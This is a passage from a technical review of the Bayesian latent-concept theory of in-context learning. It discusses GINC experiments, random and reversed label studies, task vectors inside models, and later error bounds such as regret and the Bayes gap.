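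In a small test on GPT-3, Xie and colleagues limited the test inputs to LAMBADA passages of 200 to 300 characters and varied the demonstrations. Accuracy was 69.8% with five demonstrations of similar length and 70.7% with five of 500 to 600 characters. Repeating the five short demonstrations, which lengthened the prompt without adding information, gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it.

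Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, examined the shape of the improvement. They retrained GPT-2 models on GINC and measured the probability of the correct final token after n demonstrations. If each demonstration provides the same evidence, Bayes' rule gives the curve

p(n) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(an+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(an), summed over concepts m

Here ρₘ is the prior of concept m, Pₘ is the probability of a demonstration under that concept, and a is the fitted weight of each demonstration. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as the true priors are in GINC, and the weight generally increased with demonstration length.

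When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law and higher errors for two other formulas. But when fitted to whole curves, all four had errors between 2.7% and 2.8%. The results are compatible with Bayesian updating but don't rule out other explanations, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

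The theorem does not guarantee in-context learning in GINC, even when demonstrations are ten tokens long. For the concept to be distinguishable, a demonstration would have to provide more evidence than the sum of the start error and the delimiter error. The start error is at least 4.6 nats for 100 states. Because entities rarely change, the chance of entering a given delimiter state varies at least 81-fold with the current state, so the delimiter error is at least 2 log 81, or 8.8 nats. The demonstration would therefore need more than 13.4 nats of evidence, but a rough estimate based on how GINC generates its concepts is that ten tokens provide about 6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the success of in-context learning in GINC does not contradict the theorem. Still, the experiments support the theory's general tendencies more than they test the theorem.

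### The order of demonstrations

Xie and colleagues also took ten sets of four demonstrations and tested the four-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each set. Within a set, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order, which critics have used as an objection to the Bayesian reading.

The theory allows the order of the demonstrations to have some effect, because reordering them changes the transitions between them, and a mixture of hidden Markov models can give those transitions different probabilities. The theorem covers only the limit of many demonstrations, so it doesn't bound the effect after four demonstrations.

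GINC could show how much of this variation comes from Bayesian inference itself. Its transition probabilities are known, so a program can calculate the exact posterior predictive distribution for any prompt. If the exact predictions varied as much as the transformer's, order sensitivity would be a consequence of the mixture, but if they varied much less, it would come mostly from the transformer's departures from Bayes' rule. Xie and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with the correct answers, which measures accuracy but not how closely the networks followed Bayes' rule.

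### When no demonstrations beat a few

In some versions of GINC, accuracy was higher with no demonstrations than with a few, then recovered as more were added, much as GPT-3's did on LAMBADA. This happened mainly when transitions were more predictable. GINC builds each concept from 100 random permutations of the properties, and a temperature setting determines how evenly it weights them. At the usual setting of 0.1, many permutations contribute, but at 0.01 two or three dominate, so most properties have only a few likely successors. Xie and colleagues reported the effect at 0.01, with 12 concepts and a vocabulary of 100.

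They suggest that the prompt's odd structure interferes with the model's predictions at first, and that further demonstrations then outweigh this effect. This is plausible, since predictable transitions make an unnatural join between demonstrations more surprising. But every added demonstration also adds a join. If joins hurt accuracy more than demonstrations helped, accuracy should keep falling. If they hurt it less, it is not obvious why accuracy should fall at first.

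A source of error that arises only once would explain the pattern better. With no demonstrations, the test input comes first in the text, where GINC makes all states almost equally likely. After one demonstration, the test input follows a backslash, where a low-temperature concept makes a few properties much more likely than the rest. If the demonstrations start from a different property, the model may misinterpret the test input. Adding demonstrations does not make this problem worse, and it provides more evidence about the concept. Starting the demonstrations from properties that normally follow a backslash would test this explanation.

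Swaminathan and colleagues' results also fit the idea of distraction. At length 3, one demonstration lowered their model's accuracy by about nine points, and even 64 did not restore it. The loss disappeared at lengths 8 and 10, and they suggest that the longer texts outweighed the mismatch between prompts and training documents.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers a different Bayesian explanation, in which a few demonstrations first point to the wrong task. The paper analyses an ideal predictor for a mixture of linear regression tasks. If the inputs resemble those of a misleading task, the posterior can move towards that task before there is enough evidence to learn the right one. The paper proves that error initially rises in this case if the tasks within each group are similar enough and predicting with the misleading task gives a larger error than predicting with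 no demonstrations.

It also gives an example from GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. The demonstration's content seems to have suggested question answering, which is a different problem from an unnatural join. In GINC, every demonstration follows the right concept after its starting state, so the joins and starting states are the more likely cause there.

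### Model size and architecture

The theory makes no predictions about the size or type of network. Xie and colleagues measured these accuracies with 64 demonstrations of length 10 and averaged them over five training runs. The validation loss, the average prediction penalty on unseen documents, is in brackets.

| Network | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% (1.50) | 67.4% (1.59) | 92.8% (1.45) |
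| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% (1.33) | 84.6% (1.42) | 98.4% (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% (1.33) | 88.7% (1.43) | 98.1% (1.28) |
| LSTM | 95.8% (1.35) | 95.8% (1.44) | 99.2% (1.31) |

Larger vocabularies helped because each token then reveals more about the hidden state, which is compatible with the theory.

Xie and colleagues cite the 12- and 16-layer transformers at a vocabulary size of 50 as evidence that increasing model size can improve in-context learning without improving the loss. This evidence is weak because the 95% intervals, 81.2 ± 7.1 and 84.7 ± 3.4, overlap heavily, and the larger model did no better at a vocabulary size of 150.

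The four-layer model was clearly worse, but it also had a higher loss, perhaps partly because it was undertrained. All the transformers had made five passes through the data. When Arora and colleagues instead gave every model about the same amount of computation, their four-layer model made 20 passes and reached a loss of 1.333, almost equal to the 16-layer model's 1.330. They concluded that undertraining had exaggerated the effects of size in their own fine-tuning experiments.

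Still, a low loss does not ensure in-context learning. In the same experiments, only models with at least three layers learned from demonstrations, although the two-layer model's loss of 1.348 was barely higher than the three-layer model's 1.341. With a vocabulary of 50, the LSTM scored 11 points higher than the 16-layer transformer, despite having a slightly higher loss and about a quarter as many weights. Networks that predict ordinary documents about equally well can therefore behave very differently on prompts, a possibility the proof excludes by assuming an exact fit.

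The LSTM's advantage may be specific to this language. Xie and colleagues suggest that it arises because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) repeated the comparison with a vocabulary of 100 and obtained 96.4% for an LSTM, 84.2% for a transformer and 87.1% for Mamba, a newer recurrent design. On RegBench, a benchmark of randomly generated formal languages, the order changed: the transformer scored 98.9%, Mamba 87.8% and the LSTM 73.5%. Transformers are also better at modelling real text, so a network's rank on GINC is a poor predictor of its rank on natural language.

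### From five concepts to natural language

The GINC experiments show that training on documents with a persistent hidden concept can be enough to produce in-context learning, even in small networks never trained on prompts. The synthetic data also allows experiments that are almost impossible with web text, such as removing the concepts while keeping every transition between tokens. The experiments cannot show that GPT-3 acquired the ability in the same way, or that natural documents have concepts of this kind.

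GINC's documents are also unusually similar to its prompts. About one token in ten is a backslash, so the stretches between backslashes average about nine tokens, close to the length of the longest demonstrations. The entity changes roughly 900 times per document while the concept stays the same. Hahn and Goyal question the assumption that natural language is repetitive in this way.

GINC also has only five concepts, all equally probable, which makes the right one easier to identify. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* extended GINC to 10, 20 and 30 concepts and found that accuracy rose with more documents per concept, longer documents and longer prompts. It found that accuracy also rose with more concepts, but each concept added its own documents, so the total training data grew as well. Even 30 concepts are very few compared with the range of documents on the web.

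All of GINC's prompts use familiar tokens, but people often ask language models to apply a known procedure to new material. Swaminathan and colleagues studied this with 13 list and matrix operations, such as reversing a list, and tested their model on tokens it had never seen in training. The model had to infer the hidden states and also attach the new tokens to positions in a procedure it already knew, a step they call rebinding. With rebinding, their largest model completed 91% of the prompts that gave one worked example. In-context learning can therefore involve more than choosing among stored concepts, which is all that GINC requires.

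## Which parts of a demonstration identify the concept

Unlike GINC's demonstrations, which are short strings, demonstrations in natural language visibly divide into question, label and layout. Researchers can change one of these parts while leaving the others alone. On the Bayesian account, a part helps to identify the right concept if it is more probable under that concept than under competing ones.

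### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts in which every demonstration had its correct label with prompts in which each label was drawn at random from the task's own set, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". They used 16 classification datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

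The six models ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3. Min and colleagues obtained answers from each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

In nearly all of these 12 combinations, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts with no demonstrations, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on random labels would learn nothing useful.

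Some losses were much larger than these averages, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on a financial news dataset. Several models using the direct method also barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so changing the labels could not lower their scores much. The overall result was still surprising enough to need an explanation.

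Min and colleagues then kept the random labels and changed other parts of the demonstrations:

| Further change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the inputs with unrelated sentences | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Replace the labels with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Remove the labels, or remove the inputs | close to the score without demonstrations, or below it |

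The last row suggests that pairing an input with a label matters even when the label is wrong. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, similarly reports that a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled demonstrations than with none.

### What wrong labels should do

The Stanford AI Lab post combines these experiments with Xie and colleagues' theory. It treats the inputs, the set of labels, the format and the mapping from inputs to labels as separate sources of evidence about the concept. Random labels remove the evidence in the mapping and add noise, but the other three sources may still be enough. This follows from splitting the evidence in a demonstration with input x and label y:

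log [p(x, y | θ∗) / p(x, y | θ)] = log [p(x | θ∗) / p(x | θ)] + log [p(y | x, θ∗) / p(y | x, θ)]

The left-hand term of the sum is the evidence in the input, which the 2021 proof also includes. The right-hand term covers both the set of labels and the mapping. Suppose "negative" follows a film review, and the possible concepts are sentiment labelling and topic labelling. Suppose also that sentiment labelling produces the correct label with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, while topic labelling, which normally produces words like "sport", produces "negative" with probability 0.001. The label then favours sentiment labelling by 900 to 1 if it is correct, and still by 100 to 1 if it is wrong.

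Wrong labels are much more damaging when two tasks share their inputs, format and label set. Reversed sentiment labelling, in which good reviews are labelled "negative", differs from the ordinary task only in its mapping. With the same probabilities, each correct label multiplies the odds of the ordinary task by nine, and each wrong label divides them by nine. Suppose the ordinary task starts with odds of a million to one in its favour, because reversed labels are rare in real documents. Sixteen random labels would put the reversed task ahead in about 4% of prompts, which is compatible with the small losses that Min and colleagues found. A prompt with seven labels, all wrong, would also put it ahead.

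Min and colleagues tested prompts in which all 16 labels were wrong. In classification, GPT-J's performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than without demonstrations. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on in-context tasks, kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations. Three of the five classification datasets had only two labels, so making every label wrong reversed the task. A Bayesian predictor with the probabilities above would have switched to the reversed task. If these models were Bayesian, they must have given that task a far smaller prior or treated each label as much weaker evidence.

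Random labels can also affect a model without changing its accuracy. Another possible concept is that someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Eight correct and eight wrong labels would multiply the odds of this concept against ordinary sentiment labelling by about 3,500. Since a coin favours neither label, the ordinary answer would remain the most probable, but its probability would fall towards one half. Min and colleagues' scores do not measure this loss of confidence.

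Identical labels reduce accuracy much more than random labels do. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu accepts that a Bayesian model could treat the identical labels as evidence for a task whose answer is always "cat".

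Qwen3-8B was never right when all eight labels were "cat", but it was right 42% of the time when one of the eight was "dog". Bayes' rule can produce this jump, because a single "dog" label rules out the concept that every answer is "cat". Liu, however, contrasts the jump with smooth updating.

Liu's main objection comes from prompts with nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", drawn from a list of five. Models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to the five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense labels. This argument is unconvincing, because a concept can include a set of labels, and eight nonsense labels are strong evidence that the next will be nonsense. However, copying from the prompt would explain the result equally well.

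### Larger models follow reversed labels

Some later models did respond to the labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels in two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so more than three-quarters of its answers matched the reversed labels. The accuracy of small models changed little.

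Model size was not the only factor. Accuracy fell only to chance for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models, but never clearly below chance for versions trained further on instructions. That training did improve performance with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it seems to have strengthened both the models' ability to use new mappings and their reliance on familiar word meanings.

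A Bayesian model should eventually follow a consistent reversal if its prior gives the reversed task some probability. The larger models' behaviour fits this prediction well. The smaller models may have had a lower prior for the reversed task or extracted less evidence from each label. Accuracy at a single prompt length cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Longer prompts test the Bayesian account better, because the prior should matter less as demonstrations accumulate. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared normal and reversed labels in LLaMA and Falcon models. Even with the longest context for each task, the models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. This is a problem for the simple Bayesian account, though it does not show how the models would behave with unlimited demonstrations.

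More recent open models follow reversed labels to very different degrees. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the reversal on about 52% of film reviews, although it had classified over 90% correctly without demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore influenced its answers substantially, but it did not reliably learn the reversed task. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot override the meanings of labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate has to be zero when the true and reversed labels differ, because it counts only answers that match both.

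*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models, which are non-transformer models that carry a running memory through the text, also learned reversed labels on some tasks. Models with attention still improved most as demonstrations were added.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when demonstrations conflict with written definitions. They had models classify political texts using a codebook that defined each category. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 when everything in the prompt was consistent. When the researchers changed labels in the demonstrations but left the definitions alone, its score against the original labels fell to 0.43. The demonstrations therefore changed the model's answers even though the prompt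 clearly described the task.

This result has a simpler explanation than inference about a concept. The prompts contained the labelled examples most similar to each test text, so a model could do well by copying the most common label among them. A program that did only this achieved 93% of the improvement that demonstrations gave Mistral-7B on the Pakistani reports, and 75% on sentences from party manifestos. A model's following the labels in a prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has worked out the rule behind them.

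Liu, Krishna Kumar, and Mishra and colleagues all tested open models with at most 70 billion weights, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Their results show that label sensitivity persists in newer small and medium-sized models, but are a poor guide to how readily the strongest models adopt a new label mapping.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 might recognise a task from training or pick up a new mapping from the prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated these two possibilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, calling the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning".

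The recognition test used random labels, which contain no useful mapping from inputs to labels. The learning test removed all task descriptions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, with a new assignment for each prompt. For example, "0" might mean a positive review in one prompt and a negative one in the next. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

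With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same with larger models and more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model did about 10 points better than guessing. With abstract labels, large models improved steadily with more demonstrations, while small models improved little. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and OPT-66B did about as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

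Xie and colleagues assume a fixed list of concepts. This assumption can explain how a model recognizes a concept on the list, but not how it learns that "0" means positive, unless that pairing was already on the list.

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that the family of concepts is broader and built from parts, as the Stanford AI Lab post does for GPT-3's relabelled sports and vegetables. Labelling sentiment with numbers would then combine a familiar distinction, positive versus negative, with a new assignment of labels. With two classes there are only two possible assignments, so a few demonstrations should be enough to identify the right one. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that models may map the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

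*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) offers another Bayesian explanation of how a model can follow reversed or arbitrary labels. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a set of imaginary counts for each possible next token, and the prompt adds to these counts. If the imaginary counts are small, a few examples can outweigh the old association. This explains how a mapping can change, but the change comes from updating token probabilities rather than selecting a concept from training.

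Broadening the family of concepts is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. A family that includes reversed labels, constant answers and arbitrary names can fit almost any result if researchers choose the prior after seeing the results. A stronger test would estimate the prior and the weight of each label from one set of prompts, then predict how many reversed labels it takes to change the answer in another set. The broader family also doesn't explain why small models fail to use label assignments that are so easy to infer.

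### Choosing demonstrations by concept

If demonstrations work by identifying a concept, those that identify it best should make the best prompts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, turned this idea into a method for selecting demonstrations. They added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large and trained only those tokens' numerical representations. The training made these "concept tokens", in effect a learned description of the task, help the model predict the correct label when they were placed before an input. For some tasks, the tokens instead helped it predict the input from the label.

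Wang and colleagues then used GPT-2 Large to compute the probability of the concept tokens after each of 100 labelled examples. They chose the four examples with the highest probabilities as demonstrations. This choice follows from Bayes' rule if the examples are independent given the concept and all concepts have equal priors, because the concept's posterior given all four examples is then largest when its posterior given each example is largest.

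The same four demonstrations also improved accuracy in other models. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and eight classification datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5% higher, in relative terms, than with randomly chosen demonstrations. The improvement disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the trained tokens with random words from the vocabulary.

They also tried the method on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, using Llama 2 7B to choose the demonstrations:

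| Model | Random choice | Most similar examples | Concept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.4% | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.5% | 78.1% | 81.2% |

With only 200 problems, the 0.8-point difference between the last two methods for Llama 2 70B could easily be due to chance. All three models are also old, and current models solve such problems without carefully chosen examples.

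The method is the most practical result of the latent-concept account, and the random-token control shows that the learned task information matters. The method is weaker evidence that models infer a concept when they read a prompt, because examples that are typical of a task or explain it clearly would help under almost any theory of in-context learning. The selected mathematics examples, for instance, contained more step-by-step deduction than those with low scores.

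### Evidence from inside models

A more direct test is to look for the concept in a model's internal activity and change it. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They ran the demonstrations with an unrelated word, "Plum", in place of "Corn" and copied the model's internal state at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. This list of numbers is the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the vector at the arrow in the same layer.

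Across 18 simple tasks, including translation and naming capitals, models given the vector kept about 80% to 90% of their normal accuracy. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector came from a prompt about a different word, so it could not simply contain the answer.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that added "-ing", 95% of the answers had "-ing". The vector therefore causes the prediction in these tasks, whereas a network might never use the topic information found by the classifiers described earlier.

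It is less clear that the vector represents a posterior over concepts. It could equally represent a single best guess or, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures, a linear combination of the demonstrations, which would not require the model to compare stored concepts. The tasks were also simple, with one-token answers.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a smaller part of the internal state that carries the task. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve demonstrations of a relation, such as country to capital, and corrupted versions of those prompts, for example with the labels shuffled. Accuracy was 66.0% with the intact prompts and 40.0% with the corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the internal state's 4,096 dimensions from the intact run into the corrupted run raised accuracy to 60.5%,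 which closed 78.8% of the gap. Copying all the other dimensions made no difference.

In another experiment, they inserted the same kind of information from a different relation. The answer switched to the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% when they used the same number of random dimensions.

These interventions again show that the copied dimensions affect the output, but those dimensions may not encode the concept. Tang and colleagues chose them by their association with target outputs, at layer 30 of the model's 32, and copied them from a run on the same question. The internal state may already contain the answer by then, so the copied dimensions could encode "Paris" as well as, or instead of, "name the capital". Hendel and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using an unrelated final word. Another 2026 study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context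 Inference in Large Language Models*, transferred relations between concepts from one context to another and reports that a conceptual subspace causally mediates the model's inferences.

Some evidence from inside models also supports the distinction between recognition and learning. Attention heads move information between tokens, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified different heads for the two processes. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attended more to the test input.

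*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested a similar division by separately deleting two nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions. Deleting the set that encodes familiar tasks damaged performance on those tasks but had little effect on new ones. Deleting the other set removed nearly all the benefit of context on new tasks and left performance on familiar tasks almost unchanged. This suggests that Bayesian selection among known tasks may be only one of the mechanisms behind in-context learning.

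A model may also predict well without being able to state the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested models on 48 artificial rules, such as requiring two attributes to have particular levels. Each example had seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered. The prompts contained 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to identify the rule uniquely. Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, but when asked for the rule, they named nearly every attribute as relevant. Applying the stated rules gave only 50% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

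Despite the gap, the models might use an internal concept that they cannot put into words, and the study did not intervene on their internal states to check. Because the labels contained no noise, a Bayesian predictor that considered only rules of this kind would have predicted every label correctly. The models' prediction errors therefore mean that they either considered many other rules or did not combine the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. After training on stating and applying such rules, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correctly stated 97% of new rules and predicted 98% of labels, so neither the demonstrations nor the size of the larger models explains their errors.

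## Later theorems and small transformers with known posteriors

Xie and colleagues' theorem applies to a model that fits its training documents perfectly and is given infinitely many demonstrations. It does not estimate the error of an ordinarily trained network after ten demonstrations. Later theories bound that error. Other researchers have trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate, and measured how close the networks came to it.

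### The cost of not knowing the concept

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, use a broader model of text than a mixture of hidden Markov models, which becomes one special case. Each demonstration has an input c and an output r, and a hidden concept z governs the relation between them. After the demonstrations S, a perfectly trained model predicts the output for a new input as

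p(r | c, S) = ∫ p(r | c, S, z) p(z | S) dz

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. It is the posterior predictive distribution again, but with a posterior that depends only on the demonstrations. The formula is therefore exact only if the new input adds no information about the concept.

Zhang and colleagues add a rate to this. They measure regret, which is the extra logarithmic penalty per demonstration that the model pays compared with a predictor that uses the best single concept from the start. The bound follows from one inequality. Given the inputs, the model's probability for the whole series of outputs is a sum over concepts, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

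p(r₁, …, r_t) = Σ p(z) × p(r₁, …, r_t | z) ≥ p(z∗) × p(r₁, …, r_t | z∗)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

regret ≤ log(1 / p(z∗)) / t

With 1,000 equally probable concepts, the total extra penalty cannot exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the prompt is. The average per demonstration is therefore at most 0.69 nats after ten demonstrations and 0.069 after a hundred. For a concept with a prior of one in a million, the total can reach 13.8 nats.

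The bound doesn't require concepts to be distinguishable, because confusing two concepts that assign the same probabilities to the outputs doesn't make a model's predictions worse. Xie and colleagues needed a much harder argument to handle near-copies of the right concept, because they wanted to show that the most probable answer is correct.

This simplicity comes partly from ignoring the transitions between demonstrations. If a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" counts as evidence against the right concept, the inputs carry information about z, and the inequality no longer describes the model's predictions. Regret is also averaged over the whole prompt, whereas a user usually cares only about the last answer.

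### Adding the error from training

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the average error over contexts from the training distribution, whereas Wies and colleagues assumed a small error after every possible context. One part of the bound reflects limits on what the network can represent and shrinks as the network gets deeper. Another reflects the limited amount of training text and falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tokens.

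Carrying this result over to prompts takes a further assumption, that no prompt is more than κ times as probable in use as in the training data. The regret of the trained model is then at most of the order of

log(1 / p(z∗)) / t + κ × (pretraining error)

apart from constants. For prompts that resemble ordinary documents, κ may be small. A page of unrelated facts joined by line breaks could easily be ten million times rarer in training than in use, and the bound would then allow ten million times the average error. The theorem therefore measures the gap that Xie and colleagues set aside, without closing it.

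Zhang and colleagues also analyse prompts with wrong outputs, which is relevant to the random-label experiments. The error from misidentifying the concept still vanishes as demonstrations are added, and the bound on it falls exponentially in the square root of their number. However, this result requires a single demonstration to separate the right concept from every rival by more than 2 log(1/c₀) nats, where c₀ is the lowest probability that any concept gives to any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₀ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the requirement is at least 21.6 nats. A short review with a one-word label may well fall short of that, so the theorem only weakly supports the Bayesian explanation of those experiments.

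### Attention as a form of averaging

None of this depends on the network being a transformer. Zhang and colleagues address the architecture by analyzing attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. Attention compares the query with every key and returns an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys are similar to the query.

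Suppose that each demonstration's value is a linear function of features of its key, plus Gaussian noise, and that the concept is the table of coefficients, with a Gaussian prior. The Bayesian prediction for a new query q is then

Vᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(q)

V holds the values, K the similarities between the stored keys, and k(q) the similarities between the query and each key. The constant λ allows for noise. Like attention, the formula is a weighted sum of stored values. The main difference is the inverse matrix, which corrects for redundancy. If ten demonstrations are nearly identical, ordinary attention counts all ten in full, while the Bayesian formula discounts the repetition.

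Zhang and colleagues state that the two operations agree, up to a constant factor, in an infinitely long prompt. This seems too strong. If keys are spaced evenly around a circle and every value equals its key, ordinary attention shrinks the correct answer by a factor of about 2.2. If every value instead lies at twice its key's angle, the factor is about 9.3, so no single constant fits both cases. Attention blurs together the values of neighbouring keys however long the prompt is, whereas the Bayesian estimate keeps getting sharper as the prompt grows. The resemblance makes it plausible that a transformer could learn to average in a Bayesian way, perhaps over several layers, but it doesn't show that training produces such a network.

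### Splitting the error in two

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, by Wakayama and Suzuki, separates the error that training can remove from the error that it cannot. It studies numerical prediction tasks. To produce a prompt, one first draws a family of functions, such as linear functions, and then a function f from that family. Each example in the prompt pairs an input x with f(x) plus noise. The risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and f(x) for a new input x.

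The split takes a few lines to derive. For a given prompt P, the model's prediction M is a fixed number, but f(x) is uncertain, because many functions are compatible with the examples. Let m be the posterior mean of f(x). Writing f − M as (f − m) + (m − M) and squaring gives

E[(f − M)² | P] = E[(f − m)² | P] + 2(m − M) × E[f − m | P] + (m − M)²

The middle term is zero, since m is the mean of f given P. The first term is the posterior variance of f. Averaging over prompts gives the identity:

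risk = E[(M − m)²] + E[Var(f | P)] = Bayes gap + posterior variance

For example, suppose the posterior assigns probability 0.9 to functions that predict 4 and 0.1 to functions that predict 14. The mean is 5 and the variance is 9. A model that predicts 7 has an expected squared error of 13, of which 4 is the Bayes gap. Predicting 5 would remove the Bayes gap, but no model could remove the variance of 9 without more information.

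The posterior variance depends on the mix of tasks, the noise and the number of examples, but not on the network, so more training cannot reduce it. A longer prompt can reduce it, and on average another example never increases it. An analogous identity holds for the log loss used to train language models, where the Bayes gap becomes the KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to the model's predictive distribution.

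### What reduces each part

To bound the Bayes gap, Wakayama and Suzuki simplify the transformer. Their network computes m features of each example, averages them with equal weights and combines the average with the new input. Because the average ignores order, it suits examples that are exchangeable. Assuming that the Bayesian prediction changes smoothly with the examples, the gap is at most of the order of

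m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, d the number of input variables plus one, and α a measure of smoothness between 0 and 1. More features let the network approximate the ideal predictor more finely, but they also take more data to learn. With five input variables, α = 1 and the best choice of m, the main part of the bound falls as the fourth root of pN. Halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

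To bound the posterior variance, Wakayama and Suzuki compare a predictor that must infer the family with one that is given the family. The variance is at most the lowest worst-case error that any method could achieve within the right family, plus an identification error that falls exponentially with the number of examples. This bound holds if each example, on average, adds at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong family. This condition resembles distinguishability but has no error terms for unnatural joins. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of families. According to Wakayama and Suzuki, Jeon and colleagues had already described an irreducible error in 2024, and the new result relates that error to the difficulty of the right family.

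They tested the theory on a 12-layer GPT-2 network, which uses ordinary attention. A formula that combined p and N explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap across training runs, against 3% or less for formulas with only one of them. In a harder test with three families of functions, they compared the network's squared error with that of two exact Bayesian predictors:

| Noise | Examples | Transformer | Bayes, family unknown | Bayes, family known |
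|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

The transformer stays close to the exact predictor that has the same information. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that it identifies the family after a few examples and that the remaining error is mostly inherent in the task. Their conclusion fits the noisy case, where knowing the family hardly helps after five examples. In the low-noise case, however, most of the ideal predictor's small remaining error after five examples still comes from uncertainty about the family. The posterior probability of the wrong families is only 0.1%, but their predictions are far enough off to account for most of that error.

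The theory also covers inputs that differ from those in training. Such a shift can increase the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. The posterior variance depends only on the new distribution. The Bayes gap is therefore the main concern when a language model receives an unusual prompt.

### Why small artificial tasks are a fair test

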